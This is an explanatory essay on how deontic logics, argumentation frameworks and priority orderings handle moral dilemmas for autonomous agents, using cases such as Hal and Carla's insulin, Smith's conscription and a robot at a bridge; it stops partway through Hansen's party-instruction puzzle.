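# How Formal Methods Handle Moral Dilemmas in Multi-Agent Systems

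## What is a moral dilemma, and what counts as an approximate resolution?

A moral dilemma is a situation in which every available option violates some moral requirement and no requirement clearly overrides the rest. Philosophers have discussed conflicts of duty since Plato. Researchers in logic and artificial intelligence took up the subject because a program or robot that acts without supervision can also face such a conflict, and its designers have to decide beforehand how it will choose. Their formal methods are mathematical tools, chiefly logics of obligation, rankings of options, models of decisions under uncertainty, and graphs of arguments.

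*Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (2025) gives a small example. A robot is carrying out a task near a bridge when someone in the water starts to drown. A second person on the bridge blocks the robot's path. The robot ought to rescue drowning people, and it ought not to push people into the water.

### Agents, norms and obligations

An agent is anything that at least partly perceives its surroundings and chooses actions to pursue its goals. *Dealing with ethical conflicts in autonomous agents and multi-agent systems* (Belloni, Berger and colleagues, 2015) counts people as agents, along with robots and software. It also distinguishes automated machines, such as a washing machine that repeats a fixed sequence, from autonomous ones, such as a scouting robot that has to adapt to an environment nobody could predict.

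A multi-agent system is a set of programs, robots or people that each choose actions and affect one another's outcomes. Ethical conflicts can arise in such a system in several ways. An agent's rules may be inconsistent with each other or with the principles of the system it belongs to. The agent may disagree with its human operator, or several agents may have goals that cannot all be met.

A norm is a rule that obliges, forbids or permits something, possibly under a condition ("if you borrow it, return it"). An obligation is what a norm requires of a particular agent in a particular situation. People also use "ought" and "should" outside morality. In *Addressing Moral Problems Through Practical Reasoning*, Atkinson and Bench-Capon distinguish a prudential, a moral and a legal sense of these words. The prudential sense, as in "you should wear a coat", concerns only the interests of the person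 deciding. The moral sense, as in "you should tell the truth", concerns the interests of everyone the action affects. The legal sense, as in "you should pay your taxes", depends on a legal system with authority over you.

### Strict, apparent and social dilemmas

Many moral conflicts have a right answer. In Plato's *Republic*, Socrates asks whether a man should return a borrowed weapon to a friend who has since lost his mind. He should not. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Dilemmas* explains that this is a conflict but not a dilemma, because the duty to protect people from harm overrides the duty to return what was borrowed. Demaree-Cotton and Kahane's *Moral Dilemmas* gives a more everyday case, in which you have promised to meet a friend for coffee and a child collapses in the street on your way there. Calling this a real moral dilemma would sound ridiculous.

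Other choices have a right answer but are still dreadful to make. Demaree-Cotton and Kahane describe a soldier who leaves injured civilians to die because stopping would break orders and endanger his comrades. He may be sure that he is doing the right thing, but it would be odd if the choice did not trouble him. They call this a "genuine" dilemma and reserve "ultimate" for cases in which every option is wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses "genuine" more narrowly, for conflicts in which no requirement overrides another, so "strict dilemma" is a safer name for the narrow case.

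The standard candidate for a moral dilemma comes from William Styron's novel *Sophie's Choice*. A guard at a Nazi camp tells Sophie to choose which of her two children will live and which will die, and says that both will die if she refuses. Ranking her duties does not help, because the same duty, to save her child, supports either choice.

An apparent dilemma looks like a genuine one to the agent but has a way out. Sometimes the agent does not know which duty prevails. Jean-Paul Sartre's student, torn between joining the Free French and staying with his mother, may have been in that position, since he could not tell whether he would make any difference to the war. Sometimes the agent has not found the harmless option. Kasenberg, Sarathy and colleagues (2018), in *Quasi-Dilemmas for Artificial Moral Agents*, imagine someone in the cockpit of a train whose brakes have failed. Five workers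 stand on the track ahead and one on a side track, and the junction is ten seconds away. The textbook version offers only two options, but a real cockpit has many other controls, and one of them might save everybody. Kasenberg and colleagues call a case like this a quasi-dilemma, in which every option the agent knows of breaks some requirement and the agent cannot be sure that no better one exists. Proving that there is none would mean checking every possible plan, which is rarely feasible.

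Whether a situation is a dilemma depends on the agent's options. *Ethical Dilemmas in Strategic Games* (2019) shows this with two small games. In the first, the agent has two actions, and the choice between them decides whether Alice or Bob dies. The second adds a third action that spares the agent from deciding which of them to kill. The agent can't guarantee that both survive in either game, but the paper classes only the first as a dilemma. On this account, the dilemma lies in having to choose the victim, which is a narrower condition than something bad happening whatever the agent does.

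Social dilemmas differ from moral dilemmas. In a social dilemma, each member of a group gains by acting selfishly, but if all do, everyone ends up worse off than if all had held back. Overfishing is the usual example. Limiting the catch violates no moral requirement, so a fisher has a morally acceptable option, but taking it means losing income.

Real systems can mix the two. Belloni and colleagues describe a scheduling assistant that arranges meetings with other people's assistants. Its user is busy at a certain hour and is willing to let one colleague know why, but not another. The group needs a time that suits everyone and the user wants privacy, so individual and common welfare are in tension. Whether the assistant may lie to resolve that tension is a moral question.

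### Do strict dilemmas exist?

Philosophers disagree about whether moral dilemmas exist. *Moral dilemmas* (Nair, 2015) gives a short argument that they do. Guilt is appropriate only if a person ought to have acted otherwise. In cases like Sophie's, guilt is appropriate whichever option she takes, so whichever she takes, she ought to have acted otherwise.

The weak point is the claim about guilt. A battlefield medic who amputates a leg with too little anaesthetic will rightly feel intense regret despite having done nothing wrong. Insisting that Sophie's feeling must be guilt rather than regret assumes that she did wrong, which is what the argument set out to establish. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits this objection to Conee and to McConnell's *Moral Dilemmas and Consistency in Ethics* (1978). The objection greatly weakens the appeal to guilt, but it does not show that strict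 dilemmas are impossible.

Opponents of dilemmas say that Sophie's duty is to save one child or the other, since that is the best she can do, and that she fulfils it. People already think this way about a rescuer who can reach only one of two drowning swimmers, and nobody accuses the rescuer of wrongdoing. Opponents also argue on logical grounds that conflicting duties contradict widely accepted principles about "ought". The either-or answer is harder to accept when every option is forbidden, as handing over a child surely is, and defenders of dilemmas emphasize this.

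A designer does not have to settle whether strict dilemmas exist. If they do, the robot at the bridge will do something wrong, and someone has to decide which wrong. If they don't, at least one option is permissible, and the robot still has to identify it, or choose between two that are equally good. Waiting does not avoid the choice, because the swimmer drowns in the meantime. What the robot owes afterwards also depends less on this question than one might expect. W. D. Ross held that any duty can give way to a stronger one, but he still thought that someone who rightly breaks a small promise to help a person in need should make it up to the person they let down.

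Some methods do fail to return an answer. The Ethically Compliant Autonomous System framework searches for the most rewarding plan among those that satisfy a moral principle, but Kolker, Pereira and colleagues (2025) point out in *Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning* that there may be no such plan. Reporting that none exists may be accurate, but the robot still needs a fallback.

### Hal and Carla

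Several papers in this field test their methods on the same story. Hal, a diabetic, has lost his insulin through no fault of his own. He urgently needs some to stay alive and has no time to buy any. Carla, who is also diabetic, keeps insulin in her house, but she is not at home and Hal has no permission to go in or take anything. If he takes the insulin, he may endanger Carla's life, since she will need it herself.

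How much danger Carla is in depends on who has money. If Hal has some, he can compensate Carla so she can replace the insulin before she needs it. If Hal has none but Carla does, she can buy more herself, because her need is not immediate. If neither has money, her life is in danger. Atkinson and Bench-Capon therefore give the story four possible starting points. In each, Hal can take the insulin or do nothing, and what can happen next depends on who can pay. In some versions, Hal first checks that Carla has plenty of insulin, which removes the danger to her. Kolker and colleagues instead assign a probability to each death.

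Hal's case is a moral dilemma, and not only a conflict between his self-interest and Carla's rights, in the moral sense of "should" that Atkinson and Bench-Capon use. In that sense the interests of everyone affected count, including Hal's, so his death would be a moral loss as well as a loss to him. Coleman and Christie, who debated the case earlier, both thought that Hal may take the insulin, but they disagreed about whether he then owes Carla anything.

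### Four meanings of "approximate"

An approximate resolution is the choice of an option that is best by some stated standard when no option meets every requirement. Researchers aim for at least four different kinds of approximate resolution, and the same facts can lead to different choices depending on the kind.

One aim is to obey as many norms as possible, or the weightiest ones. If the robot at the bridge must also report its position, it can report and rescue, or report and refrain from pushing, but it cannot do all three. Each pair is a maximal set of norms, meaning that the robot can obey both but adding the third would create a conflict. *Acting for the Right Reasons* (2024) describes an agent at the same bridge that has two such sets and no priority between the duties, so it picks a set at random. If a human judge thinks one duty matters more, the judge's feedback lets the agent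 revise its priorities for next time.

Another approach ranks the options, or the principles behind them, and chooses the highest-ranked option, which may still be bad. Ranking and counting can easily give different results. If one plan breaks two minor norms and another breaks a single grave one, counting violations favours the second. A lexicographic order, which compares options by the most important criterion first and uses lower criteria only to break ties, favours the first.

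A third standard is to minimise the chance of justified reproach. It comes from the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson's procedure of hypothetical retrospection, which *Uncertain Machine Ethical Decisions Using Hypothetical Retrospection* (Kolker, Dennis and colleagues, 2023) turns into a program. The agent imagines looking back from each possible outcome and asks whether the decision was flawed, given what it knew at the time. For example, a company might have to choose between making a beauty product and researching a drug with a 50% chance of saving lives. If it chooses the research and the research fails, nobody can fault the decision, because the gamble was reasonable. If it makes the beauty product, critics can fault it for passing up the chance to save lives. When every option could draw justified reproach, the agent chooses the one least likely to do so.

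Finally, "approximate" can have its ordinary computing sense of an answer that is near enough when the exact one would take too much computation. Time pressure has a similar effect. Kasenberg and colleagues quote the philosopher Philippa Foot, who wanted people to "rack [their] brains for a way out" before accepting that a conflict is real, but a machine ten seconds from a junction has to stop looking at some point. They propose that the machine end the search while it still has time to carry out the least immoral action found so far, which may not be close to the best one.

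This last sense differs from the others because an agent that cuts its search short may miss a better option. It may even miss one that breaks no norm, in which case there was never a dilemma. An agent that finds the best option by counting norms, by ranking, or by reproach still falls short of full compliance, but no better option was available by its own standard.

### How an argumentation framework works

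Some of these methods represent a moral problem as a set of arguments. The standard tool is the argumentation framework, introduced by the computer scientist Phan Minh Dung, which consists of a set of arguments and a record of which attacks which. It is used to determine which arguments can be accepted together, based only on the attacks and not on the arguments' content. A set of arguments is admissible if no member attacks another and if, whenever an outside argument attacks a member, some member attacks it back. A preferred extension is an admissible set that is not contained in any larger admissible set. Where the attacks form no cycles, there is exactly one preferred extension, and it is easy to find by accepting every argument that nothing attacks, deleting whatever those arguments attack, and repeating.

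Bench-Capon (2003), in *Persuasion in Practical Argument Using Value-based Argumentation Frameworks*, applies this to Coleman's view of Hal and Carla, with three arguments:

- A: Hal may take the insulin, because a person may use someone else's property to save their own life.
- B: It is wrong to infringe another person's property rights.
- C: If Hal compensates Carla, he has not infringed her rights.

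B attacks A, and C attacks B. Nothing attacks C, so C stands and defeats B. That leaves nothing attacking A, so A stands too. Hal may therefore take the insulin, but he must pay for it.

Cycles of attack are harder to resolve. In the bridge case, "rescue the swimmer" and "do not push anyone" attack each other, so each forms a preferred extension by itself. A cautious reasoner accepts neither, because it requires an argument to appear in every preferred extension, while a more permissive reasoner can defend either, because it requires only one. Bench-Capon interprets even-length cycles like this one as dilemmas, which require a choice that the framework does not determine.

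The procedure can give a strange result even without a cycle. Christie objected to compulsory payment on the ground that nobody should die because they are poor. If we add this as argument D, attacking C, and run the procedure again, D stands and deletes C, so B survives and deletes A. Adding an argument that Christie offered in Hal's favour therefore leads to the conclusion that it is wrong for Hal to take the insulin at all. Bench-Capon's remedy is to label each argument with the value it serves (life for A and D, property for B and C) and to let an attack fail when the audience ranks the attacked argument's value above the attacker's.

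## Why does the standard logic of obligation fail when duties conflict?

An argumentation framework records only attacks between arguments, whereas deontic logic, the logic of obligation and permission, specifies which obligations follow from others. Standard deontic logic fails in the bridge case because the robot's duties to rescue and not to push lead to a contradiction. The obvious repair is hardly better, because it gives the robot a duty to do everything.

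### The axioms and the ideal worlds

Standard deontic logic adds one symbol, O, to propositional logic. OA means "it ought to be that A", where A is a sentence such as "the robot rescues the swimmer". As in propositional logic, ¬A means "not A", A ∧ B means "A and B", A ∨ B means "A or B or both", and A → B means "if A then B". PA means "A is permissible" and is defined as ¬O¬A, "it is not the case that A ought not to be".

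The system goes back to the philosopher G. H. von Wright. Pigozzi and van der Torre (2017), in *Multiagent Deontic Logic and its Challenges from a Normative Systems Perspective*, set it out as all the truths of propositional logic plus two axioms:

- K: O(A → B) → (OA → OB). If it ought to be that A brings B with it, and A ought to be, then B ought to be.
- D: OA → ¬O¬A. If A ought to be, then it is not the case that not-A ought to be. This is the consistency axiom.

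The logic also has two rules. Modus ponens allows inferring B from A and A → B, and necessitation allows inferring OA from a theorem A.

Two further principles follow, and nearly everything below depends on them. Inheritance is the principle that if A logically implies B, then OA implies OB. Necessitation turns A → B into O(A → B), and K then gives OA → OB. Agglomeration is the principle that OA and OB together imply O(A ∧ B). It follows from applying necessitation to the tautology A → (B → (A ∧ B)) and then using K twice.

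The usual interpretation of O relies on possible worlds, which are complete ways things could be. Each world has a set of ideal alternatives, in which everything is as it ought to be, and OA is true at a world when A is true in all of its ideal alternatives. The model also requires every world to have at least one ideal alternative, which makes axiom D true. This requirement causes the failure when duties conflict. If both of the robot's duties hold, there must be a possible world that satisfies both, but no possible world contains a robot that rescues the swimmer without pushing anyone.

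### Two routes to a contradiction

In the most direct kind of conflict, the robot ought to push the person and also ought not to. Let A be "the robot pushes the person".

1. OA (premise)
2. O¬A (premise)
3. OA → ¬O¬A (axiom D)
4. ¬O¬A (from 1 and 3 by modus ponens)

Lines 2 and 4 contradict each other. In classical logic, a contradiction implies every sentence, so a program reasoning by these rules could prove any statement, including ones unrelated to duties.

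Most conflicts are less direct. The robot ought to rescue, and on this bridge a rescue requires a push, though nobody has told it to push people. Lou Goble gives an everyday example in his chapter of Gabbay, Horty and colleagues' *Handbook of Deontic Logic and Normative Systems* (2013). Ada has promised to take her son to the circus on Friday afternoon, and she ought to attend a committee meeting at the same time. Let A be "Ada goes to the circus", let B be "Ada attends the meeting", and write ◇ for "it is possible that". The principle that "ought" implies "can" is OA → ◇A.

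1. OA (premise)
2. OB (premise)
3. ¬◇(A ∧ B) (premise: she cannot do both)
4. O(A ∧ B) (from 1 and 2 by agglomeration)
5. ◇(A ∧ B) (from 4, because "ought" implies "can")

Lines 3 and 5 contradict each other, and the derivation does not use axiom D directly. The argument also works for larger groups of duties, such as three errands when the afternoon is long enough for any two but not all three.

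Axiom D also rules out Ada's conflict if inheritance is extended from logical implication to what is unavoidable in the circumstances. Ada ought to go to the circus, and going means missing the meeting, so by inheritance she ought to miss the meeting. But she also ought to attend it, and axiom D doesn't allow both obligations. A logic that allows conflicts must therefore weaken agglomeration or "ought implies can" to block the first argument, and inheritance or axiom D to block this one.

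### Dropping the consistency axiom

The cheapest repair is to delete axiom D and "ought implies can" and leave everything else in place, as E. J. Lemmon proposed in 1962. A conflict is then no longer a contradiction. But look at what follows from one:

1. OA (premise)
2. O¬A (premise)
3. O(A ∧ ¬A) (from 1 and 2 by agglomeration)
4. (A ∧ ¬A) → B (a truth of classical logic, for any B)
5. O(A ∧ ¬A) → OB (from 4 by inheritance)
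6. OB (from 3 and 5)

B can be any sentence, so the robot ought to set fire to the bridge and also ought not to. Logicians call this deontic explosion. In terms of worlds, deleting D allows a world to have no ideal alternatives. Every sentence is then vacuously true in all of them, just as all of a childless man's children are tall, and so every sentence is obligatory in that world.

Explosion is arguably worse than the original contradiction, which would at least show up as an error. A planner built on the weakened logic would instead receive a list of duties that includes every action.

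### The Smith argument

A logic can avoid explosion by being too weak to prove much, so logicians also check that a repaired logic still supports ordinary good reasoning. Their standard test case comes from the philosopher John Horty. Smith's country requires him to fight in the army or perform alternative national service, but his conscience forbids him to fight. Intuitively, he ought to perform alternative service. With f for "Smith fights" and s for "Smith performs alternative service", the argument goes from O(f ∨ s) and O¬f to Os.

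Smith can satisfy both requirements, O(f ∨ s) and O¬f, so they do not conflict, and standard deontic logic handles his case without trouble. Agglomeration combines them into O((f ∨ s) ∧ ¬f). Since (f ∨ s) ∧ ¬f implies s, inheritance gives Os.

Smith's case shows that we can't avoid the problem by giving the "ought" of law and the "ought" of conscience separate operators. Conflicts between the two would then be harmless, but Smith's conclusion that he ought to do alternative service would no longer follow, because it depends on an "ought" that draws on both. The law alone doesn't require alternative service, since he could fight, and neither does his conscience, since he could do nothing.

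Smith's reasoning is explosive when its premises conflict. Suppose the country withdraws the alternative and orders him to fight, while his conscience still forbids it. Let b be "Smith robs a bank".

1. Of (premise)
2. O¬f (premise)
3. O(f ∨ b) (from 1 by inheritance, since f implies f ∨ b)
4. Ob (from 2 and 3, by the same pattern as the Smith argument)

So if a logic has unrestricted inheritance and accepts the Smith pattern in every case, a conflict between Smith's duties implies that he ought to rob banks. To avoid this, the logic has to accept the pattern selectively or restrict inheritance.

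### Restricting agglomeration

Bernard Williams suggested in 1965 that agglomeration is the principle to give up, and Ruth Barcan Marcus argued for this again in 1980. On this view, Ada ought to go to the circus and ought to attend the meeting, but it does not follow that she ought to do both. "Ought implies can" still holds, because she can fulfil either duty on its own.

A natural model uses several sets of ideal worlds, one for each standard or source of obligation, and OA is true when A holds throughout at least one set. Conflicting obligations are then consistent, and they do not make everything obligatory. But the Smith argument fails. Smith fights and does not serve in some worlds that are ideal by the law's standard, and he does neither in some that are ideal by his conscience, so neither set guarantees s.

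A defender can reply that the missing conclusion is unnecessary, because Smith will end up in alternative service anyway if he does everything he ought to. Horty answers that other duties may depend on that conclusion. If Smith ought to enrol in a training programme whenever he ought to do alternative service, a logic without Os can't derive his duty to enrol. This seems right for planning as well as philosophy, since plans consist largely of such dependent steps.

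A milder proposal keeps agglomeration only for obligations that can be met together. The Smith argument passes this test, because "fight or serve" and "do not fight" are compatible. But "fight or rob a bank" and "do not fight" are also compatible, and Van der Torre and Tan (2000), in *Two-Phase Deontic Logic*, show that the bank-robbing derivation still works. Giordani (2020) points out that putting the same consistency condition on inheritance does not help either, because each step in the derivation involves only things that are possible. The reason to distrust "fight or rob a bank" is that it comes from a duty that is itself under dispute, which a consistency check does not detect.

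Van der Torre and Tan's solution is to control the order of the steps. Their logic has two kinds of obligation. Phase-one obligations can be combined, if they are compatible, but not weakened. They can then be converted into phase-two obligations, which can be weakened but not combined. Smith's reasoning fits this order because it combines the premises into "do not fight, and serve", converts the result, and then weakens it to "serve". The argument for robbing a bank needs the opposite order, because it weakens "fight" to "fight or rob a bank" and then has to combine that with another obligation.

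One drawback of the two-phase logic is that it has two "oughts" where ordinary language has one, which Strasser, Beirlaen and Meheus (2012), in *Tolerating Deontic Conflicts by Adaptively Restricting Inheritance*, call strange from an intuitive point of view. Another appears in a variant of the Smith case that Goble discusses. Thomas ought to pay federal taxes and either fight or do alternative service. He also ought neither to pay the taxes nor to fight. His duties about taxes conflict, but the rest of his situation looks just like Smith's, so it is natural to conclude that he ought to do alternative service. Reaching that conclusion requires weakening the duties to set the taxes aside and then combining what remains, but the two-phase logic forbids weakening before combining.

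In 1973, the philosopher Bas van Fraassen wondered whether any logic of ought-statements alone could correctly handle conflicts between duties, or whether it would have to mention the imperatives behind those statements. His own account and Horty's later one both mention the imperatives.

### Restricting inheritance

People doubted inheritance long before anyone used it to derive explosions. Stephen Langton, who died in 1228, observed that a man can visit his sick father only if his father is sick, yet someone who wills the visit does not will the sickness. Likewise, if the man ought to visit his sick father, it does not follow that his father ought to be sick. Modern critics prefer the example of a letter. If you ought to post it, inheritance implies that you ought to post it or burn it. Prakken and Sergot argue, however, that some form of inheritance has to stay, because a person who ought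 not to kill must be able to infer that they ought not to kill by strangling.

Goble's logics for dilemmas, published in 2004 and 2005, keep inheritance for duties that are not in dispute. Where A implies B, OB follows from OA only if A is also permissible, meaning that there is no obligation to the contrary. This stops both explosions. When Smith ought to fight and ought not to, fighting is not permissible in this sense, so it does not follow that he ought to fight or rob a bank. The older derivation through A ∧ ¬A also fails, because these logics keep the rule that every logical truth ought to be. That includes ¬(A ∧ ¬A), so A ∧ ¬A is never permissible.

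In the original Smith argument, agglomeration still gives "do not fight, and serve", but the logic can derive "serve" only with the extra premise that it is permissible to serve without fighting. Goble treats this premise as implicit in the story, which is reasonable for Smith but awkward as a general method. Strasser and colleagues object that somebody has to work out, outside the logic, which permissions are safe to add. In their example, an agent ought to do A, ought to do B, and ought to do C or D, but ought not to combine A with C or B with D. No single duty looks suspicious, yet a user who declares A, B and "C or D" all permissible creates a contradiction, and the system explodes.

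Their remedy is an adaptive logic, which treats every duty as free of conflict until the premises give reason to think otherwise. Under Goble's rule, if A ought to be and implies B, then either B ought to be or A is in conflict. The adaptive logic concludes that B ought to be on the condition that A is not in conflict, and withdraws the conclusion if a later step in the proof casts doubt on that condition. When the premises contain no conflict, its conclusions are exactly those of standard deontic logic, so Smith's argument holds without any additions. The drawback is that a conclusion may be withdrawn and later restored as the proof proceeds.

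Strasser and colleagues also try the logic on Sartre's student, who ought to stay with his mother, ought to fight, and cannot do both. They add an unrelated duty to pay taxes and vote. The logic correctly implies that he ought to pay taxes, and it does not combine staying and fighting into a single duty. It also implies that he ought to stay or fight, because that follows from either duty and at least one of them can be treated as undisputed.

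It is less clear what should follow when one duty combines disputed and undisputed parts. Suppose you ought to take the train to London and buy a ticket, but you also ought not to take the train. In Strasser and colleagues' adaptive logic, it doesn't follow that you ought to buy a ticket, which is the result they want. Goble gives a case of nearly the same form in which the opposite answer looks right. Roberts ought to pay federal taxes and register for national service, but he also ought not to pay the taxes and ought to volunteer with the homeless. Most people would say that he still ought to register, but in the adaptive logic it follows only that he ought to register or volunteer. The cases differ because a ticket is useless without the journey, while registering has nothing to do with taxes, and the formulas don't represent this difference.

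Goble compared thirteen logics on whether they allow conflicts, avoid explosion and support five such arguments, including those of Smith, Thomas and Roberts. Only two closely related systems met all these criteria. These "basic" logics include the Smith pattern as an axiom and allow a conjunction to be split into its parts, but they have no general rule of inheritance. In particular, they do not allow the step from OA to O(A ∨ B).

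The logics with the perfect score still have weaknesses. To block explosion, they must refuse to treat some logically equivalent sentences as interchangeable, so a duty to do A does not automatically imply a duty to do "A, and also A or B". What follows from a norm can then depend on how it is worded. The logics also cannot derive Prakken and Sergot's example. "Do not kill by strangling" amounts to "do not kill or do not strangle", and deriving it from "do not kill" requires the step that these logics leave out. Goble himself says that the systems seem ad hoc and notes that they have no model of what their formulas mean.

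### Paraconsistent logics

All the repairs so far keep classical logic. A paraconsistent logic replaces it with one in which a contradiction does not imply everything. Newton da Costa and Walter Carnielli built the first paraconsistent deontic logics in 1986. Agglomeration can stay, so a conflict still produces O(A ∧ ¬A), but an obligation to do an arbitrary B no longer follows, because A ∧ ¬A does not imply B. The agent still has an obligation to do something impossible, which is hard to accept.

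Vaz and Maruchi (2025), in *Modeling deontic inconsistencies in moral dilemmas*, defend a system of this type called DPI. They argue that moral dilemmas are a much better use for such systems than the puzzle to which earlier authors had applied them, about what a person ought to do after neglecting a duty. DPI has an extra operator that marks a sentence as free of dilemma. If A carries the mark, OA and O¬A together make everything obligatory, as in the classical case; otherwise, they do not.

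DPI does not validate the Smith argument, because the argument depends on the step from "f or s" and "not f" to "s". That step is unsafe once f and ¬f can both be true, since f alone then makes "f or s" true. DPI still allows the step from OA to O(A ∨ B), so if it also accepted the Smith pattern, the bank-robbing derivation would be valid and the system would explode. Marking "Smith fights" as free of dilemma doesn't help, because the mark takes effect only when Smith both ought to fight and ought not to, and in the original story no one tells him outright to fight.

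In a related system, whose marker applies to ordinary sentences, Os does follow if we add the premise that "Smith fights" ought to behave consistently, meaning that no ideal world makes both it and its negation true. As with Goble's permissions, someone has to add that premise manually. Ordinary reasoning uses the step from "f or s" and "not f" to "s" so often that this requirement seems a serious drawback for a robot that meets dilemmas only occasionally.

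### Allowing a conflict does not resolve it

The adaptive version of Goble's logic is probably the most attractive of these repairs for a designer. It preserves the Smith argument and keeps conflicts from affecting the robot's other duties. In the bridge case, however, it yields at most that the robot ought to rescue, that it ought not to push, and that it ought to do one or the other, which adds nothing to the information the robot already had.

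No adjustment to the axioms would change this. Goble, who explicitly leaves aside the question of how to decide, notes that Ada's choice may be easy. Her presence at the meeting might matter very little, while her son has looked forward to the circus for weeks. Or her career might depend on the meeting, and her son might be a bit afraid of the circus. The premises in both versions are OA, OB and ¬◇(A ∧ B), but the right choice is different.

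## How can an agent obey as much as possible when its norms conflict?

Ada's situation is easier to handle if we ask which of her norms she can follow together, rather than which ought-statements are true. Her promise and her duty to attend the meeting are both in force. She cannot fulfill both, but a list containing both is not contradictory.

Philosophers have a separate reason to think in terms of lists of norms. Logic is usually about which truths follow from which, but "attend the meeting!" does not seem to be true or false, so it is unclear how it could serve as a premise. Hansen, in *Is there a Logic of Imperatives?*, calls this puzzle Jørgensen's dilemma and says the philosophical consensus is that imperatives lack truth values. Kalinowski disagreed, arguing that ordinary people do call moral and legal norms true. A designer doesn't have to settle that argument, because "Ada ought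 to attend the meeting" can be a true statement about what her list requires whether or not the norms on it are themselves true or false.

### Scores and maximal sets

Van Fraassen's 1973 account starts from the imperatives in force. Each possible outcome's score is the set of imperatives it fulfils. OA ("it ought to be that A") is true when A holds in some possible outcome whose score is not contained in the score of any outcome where A fails.

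Suppose the robot at the bridge must also report its position. Pushing past, rescuing and reporting scores {rescue, report}, while holding back and reporting scores {do not push, report}. Only outcomes with a rescue have "rescue" in their score, so the robot ought to rescue. By the same reasoning, it ought not to push, and it ought to report. It does not follow that it ought to rescue without pushing, because no possible outcome includes both. Nor does it follow that it ought to set fire to the bridge, because any outcome with a fire has a counterpart without one that scores just as well.

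This approach also handles the Smith argument correctly. If Smith does alternative service and doesn't fight, he fulfils both "fight or serve" and "do not fight". Without the service he can fulfil only one of them, so he ought to serve. If the country withdraws the alternative and orders him to fight, he still has no duty to rob a bank, because a robbery wouldn't help him fulfil more of his norms.

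Two decades later, Horty connected this account to default logic, whose rules can have exceptions. The standard example is the rule that birds fly. If you know that Tweety is a bird, you may conclude that Tweety flies, as long as nothing else you know rules it out. If you then learn that Tweety is a penguin, you withdraw the conclusion. Sometimes two rules conflict, and you can apply either but not both. The rules then lead to more than one set of conclusions, each called an extension.

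In *Moral dilemmas and nonmonotonic logic*, Horty (1994) turns each of van Fraassen's imperatives into a default of the form "conclude B unless something rules out B". On van Fraassen's account, OA ("it ought to be that A") is then true exactly when A belongs to at least one extension. Each extension contains everything that follows from one maximal set of norms, meaning a set to which no other norm can be added without creating a conflict. An agent can therefore look for maximal sets instead of scoring every outcome, although finding all of them may take a lot of computation.

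The results depend on what counts as one norm. Thomas, from the previous section, ought to pay taxes and to either fight or serve. He also ought neither to pay nor to fight. If we enter these as two norms, they conflict, so each forms a maximal set by itself, and neither set requires him to serve. If we enter them as four norms (pay, fight or serve, do not pay, do not fight), there are again two maximal sets, but both include "fight or serve" and "do not fight", so he ought to serve.

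This sensitivity is useful to some extent. The formulas in the previous section could not distinguish Roberts, who still ought to register, from the traveller who no longer needs a ticket. Listing taxes and registration as two norms, and the journey with its ticket as one, captures the difference. But the logic does not determine how to divide the norms, so somebody has to decide that separately.

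### Bold and cautious readings

Van Fraassen's definition is bold because it says that A ought to be the case if some maximal set requires it. The robot therefore ought to rescue and ought not to push, which describes its predicament correctly but does not settle what it should do. On a cautious reading, A ought to be the case only if every maximal set requires it. The robot then ought to report, because both of its maximal sets include reporting, but it has no duty to rescue or to refrain from pushing.

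The cautious reading satisfies all the rules of standard deontic logic, including agglomeration and the consistency axiom, by deleting the conflicting duties. A robot that follows it literally could report its position and then treat saving the drowning swimmer as optional, which is arguably worse than being told that it has two duties it cannot combine.

Sometimes all the maximal sets support the same conclusion, but for different reasons. Sartre's student has one maximal set that requires staying with his mother and another that requires fighting. Both imply that he ought to stay or fight, though no single norm requires this. Logicians call this a floating conclusion. *Skepticism and floating conclusions* (Horty, 2002) argues that such conclusions count against accepting whatever all the extensions support. The worry seems more serious for evidence than for duties. If two witnesses contradict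 each other, you have some reason to distrust both, and so to distrust whatever their stories share. But two promises are still promises when you cannot keep both, and a student who neither stayed nor fought would fail in both duties.

### Priorities, and four norms for Hal

An agent can use a priority order to choose between maximal sets. If the norms are unconditional, the agent goes through them from most to least important and keeps each one it can obey along with those already kept. If the order has no ties, exactly one maximal set remains.

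Take the version of Hal and Carla in which Hal has money and Carla has none, so taking the insulin endangers her life only if he does not pay. Give him four norms:

- Life: stay alive.
- Property: do not take other people's belongings without permission.
- Safety: do not endanger another person's life.
- Compensation: if you take something, pay for it.

| Hal's option | Life | Property | Safety | Compensation |
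|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take the insulin and pay | kept | broken | kept | kept |
| Take it without paying | kept | broken | broken | broken |
| Leave it | broken | kept | kept | kept (does not apply) |

Hal cannot obey both the life and property norms, but he can obey either one along with the other two norms. The maximal sets are therefore {life, safety, compensation} and {property, safety, compensation}. Safety and compensation appear in both sets, so the cautious reading rules out taking the insulin without paying. But it leaves open the question Hal actually faces, whether to take the insulin and pay for it or leave it and die.

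If the norms are ranked in the order safety, life, property, compensation, Hal keeps safety first and then life. Keeping life means taking the insulin, and keeping both means paying for it. He then has to drop property, but he can keep compensation.

If the agent takes the norms in the order property, safety, life, compensation, he obeys the property norm by leaving the insulin. He can also satisfy the safety and compensation norms, but he has to drop the life norm, and he dies.

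The answer also depends on the facts. If neither Hal nor Carla has any money, Hal can no longer pay, so the maximal sets are {life} and {property, safety, compensation}. Under the order that puts safety first, which previously required Hal to take the insulin, he must now leave it, because taking it would endanger Carla.

Some priorities come from the norms themselves. In an example of Horty's, you should not eat with your fingers, but if the dish is asparagus, you should. The norm about asparagus overrides the general one because it is more specific, so this is an exception rather than a dilemma, and no separate ranking is needed. But neither of Hal's norms about life and property is a special case of the other, so their ranking has to come from outside the norms.

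### The order puzzle

Priorities are much harder to apply when norms are conditional. In Hansen's example, three people give you instructions about a party. Your mother says that if you drink anything, you must not drive. Your best friend says that if you go, you must drive. An acquaintance says that if you go, you must have a drink with them. Your mother's instruction matters most and the acquaintance's least. You decide to go.

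Hansen thinks it is quite clear that you should drive and refuse the drink, which disappoints only the acquaintance. It is much less clear which procedure would reach that answer. Three plausible ones give three different results:

- **Apply norms as their conditions come true, most important first.** When you arrive, your mother's rule does not apply yet, because you have drunk nothing. You commit yourself to driving, as your friend asked, and then accept the drink. Your mother's rule now applies, but it clashes with a commitment you have already made, so the procedure skips it. You drink and drive, and break the most important norm of all.
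- **Guess the outcome and check it.** Guess that you will drink and not drive. All three norms then apply. Your mother's comes first and rules out driving, your friend's request fails, and the drink goes ahead, which is what you guessed. No other guess confirms itself in this way. You have let down your friend to please an acquaintance.
- **Choose the norms before applying any of them.** Go down the ranking and keep each norm if you could still obey it together with those already kept. Your mother's and your friend's instructions fit together as long as you stay sober. The acquaintance's does not fit, so you drop it. You drive and do not drink.

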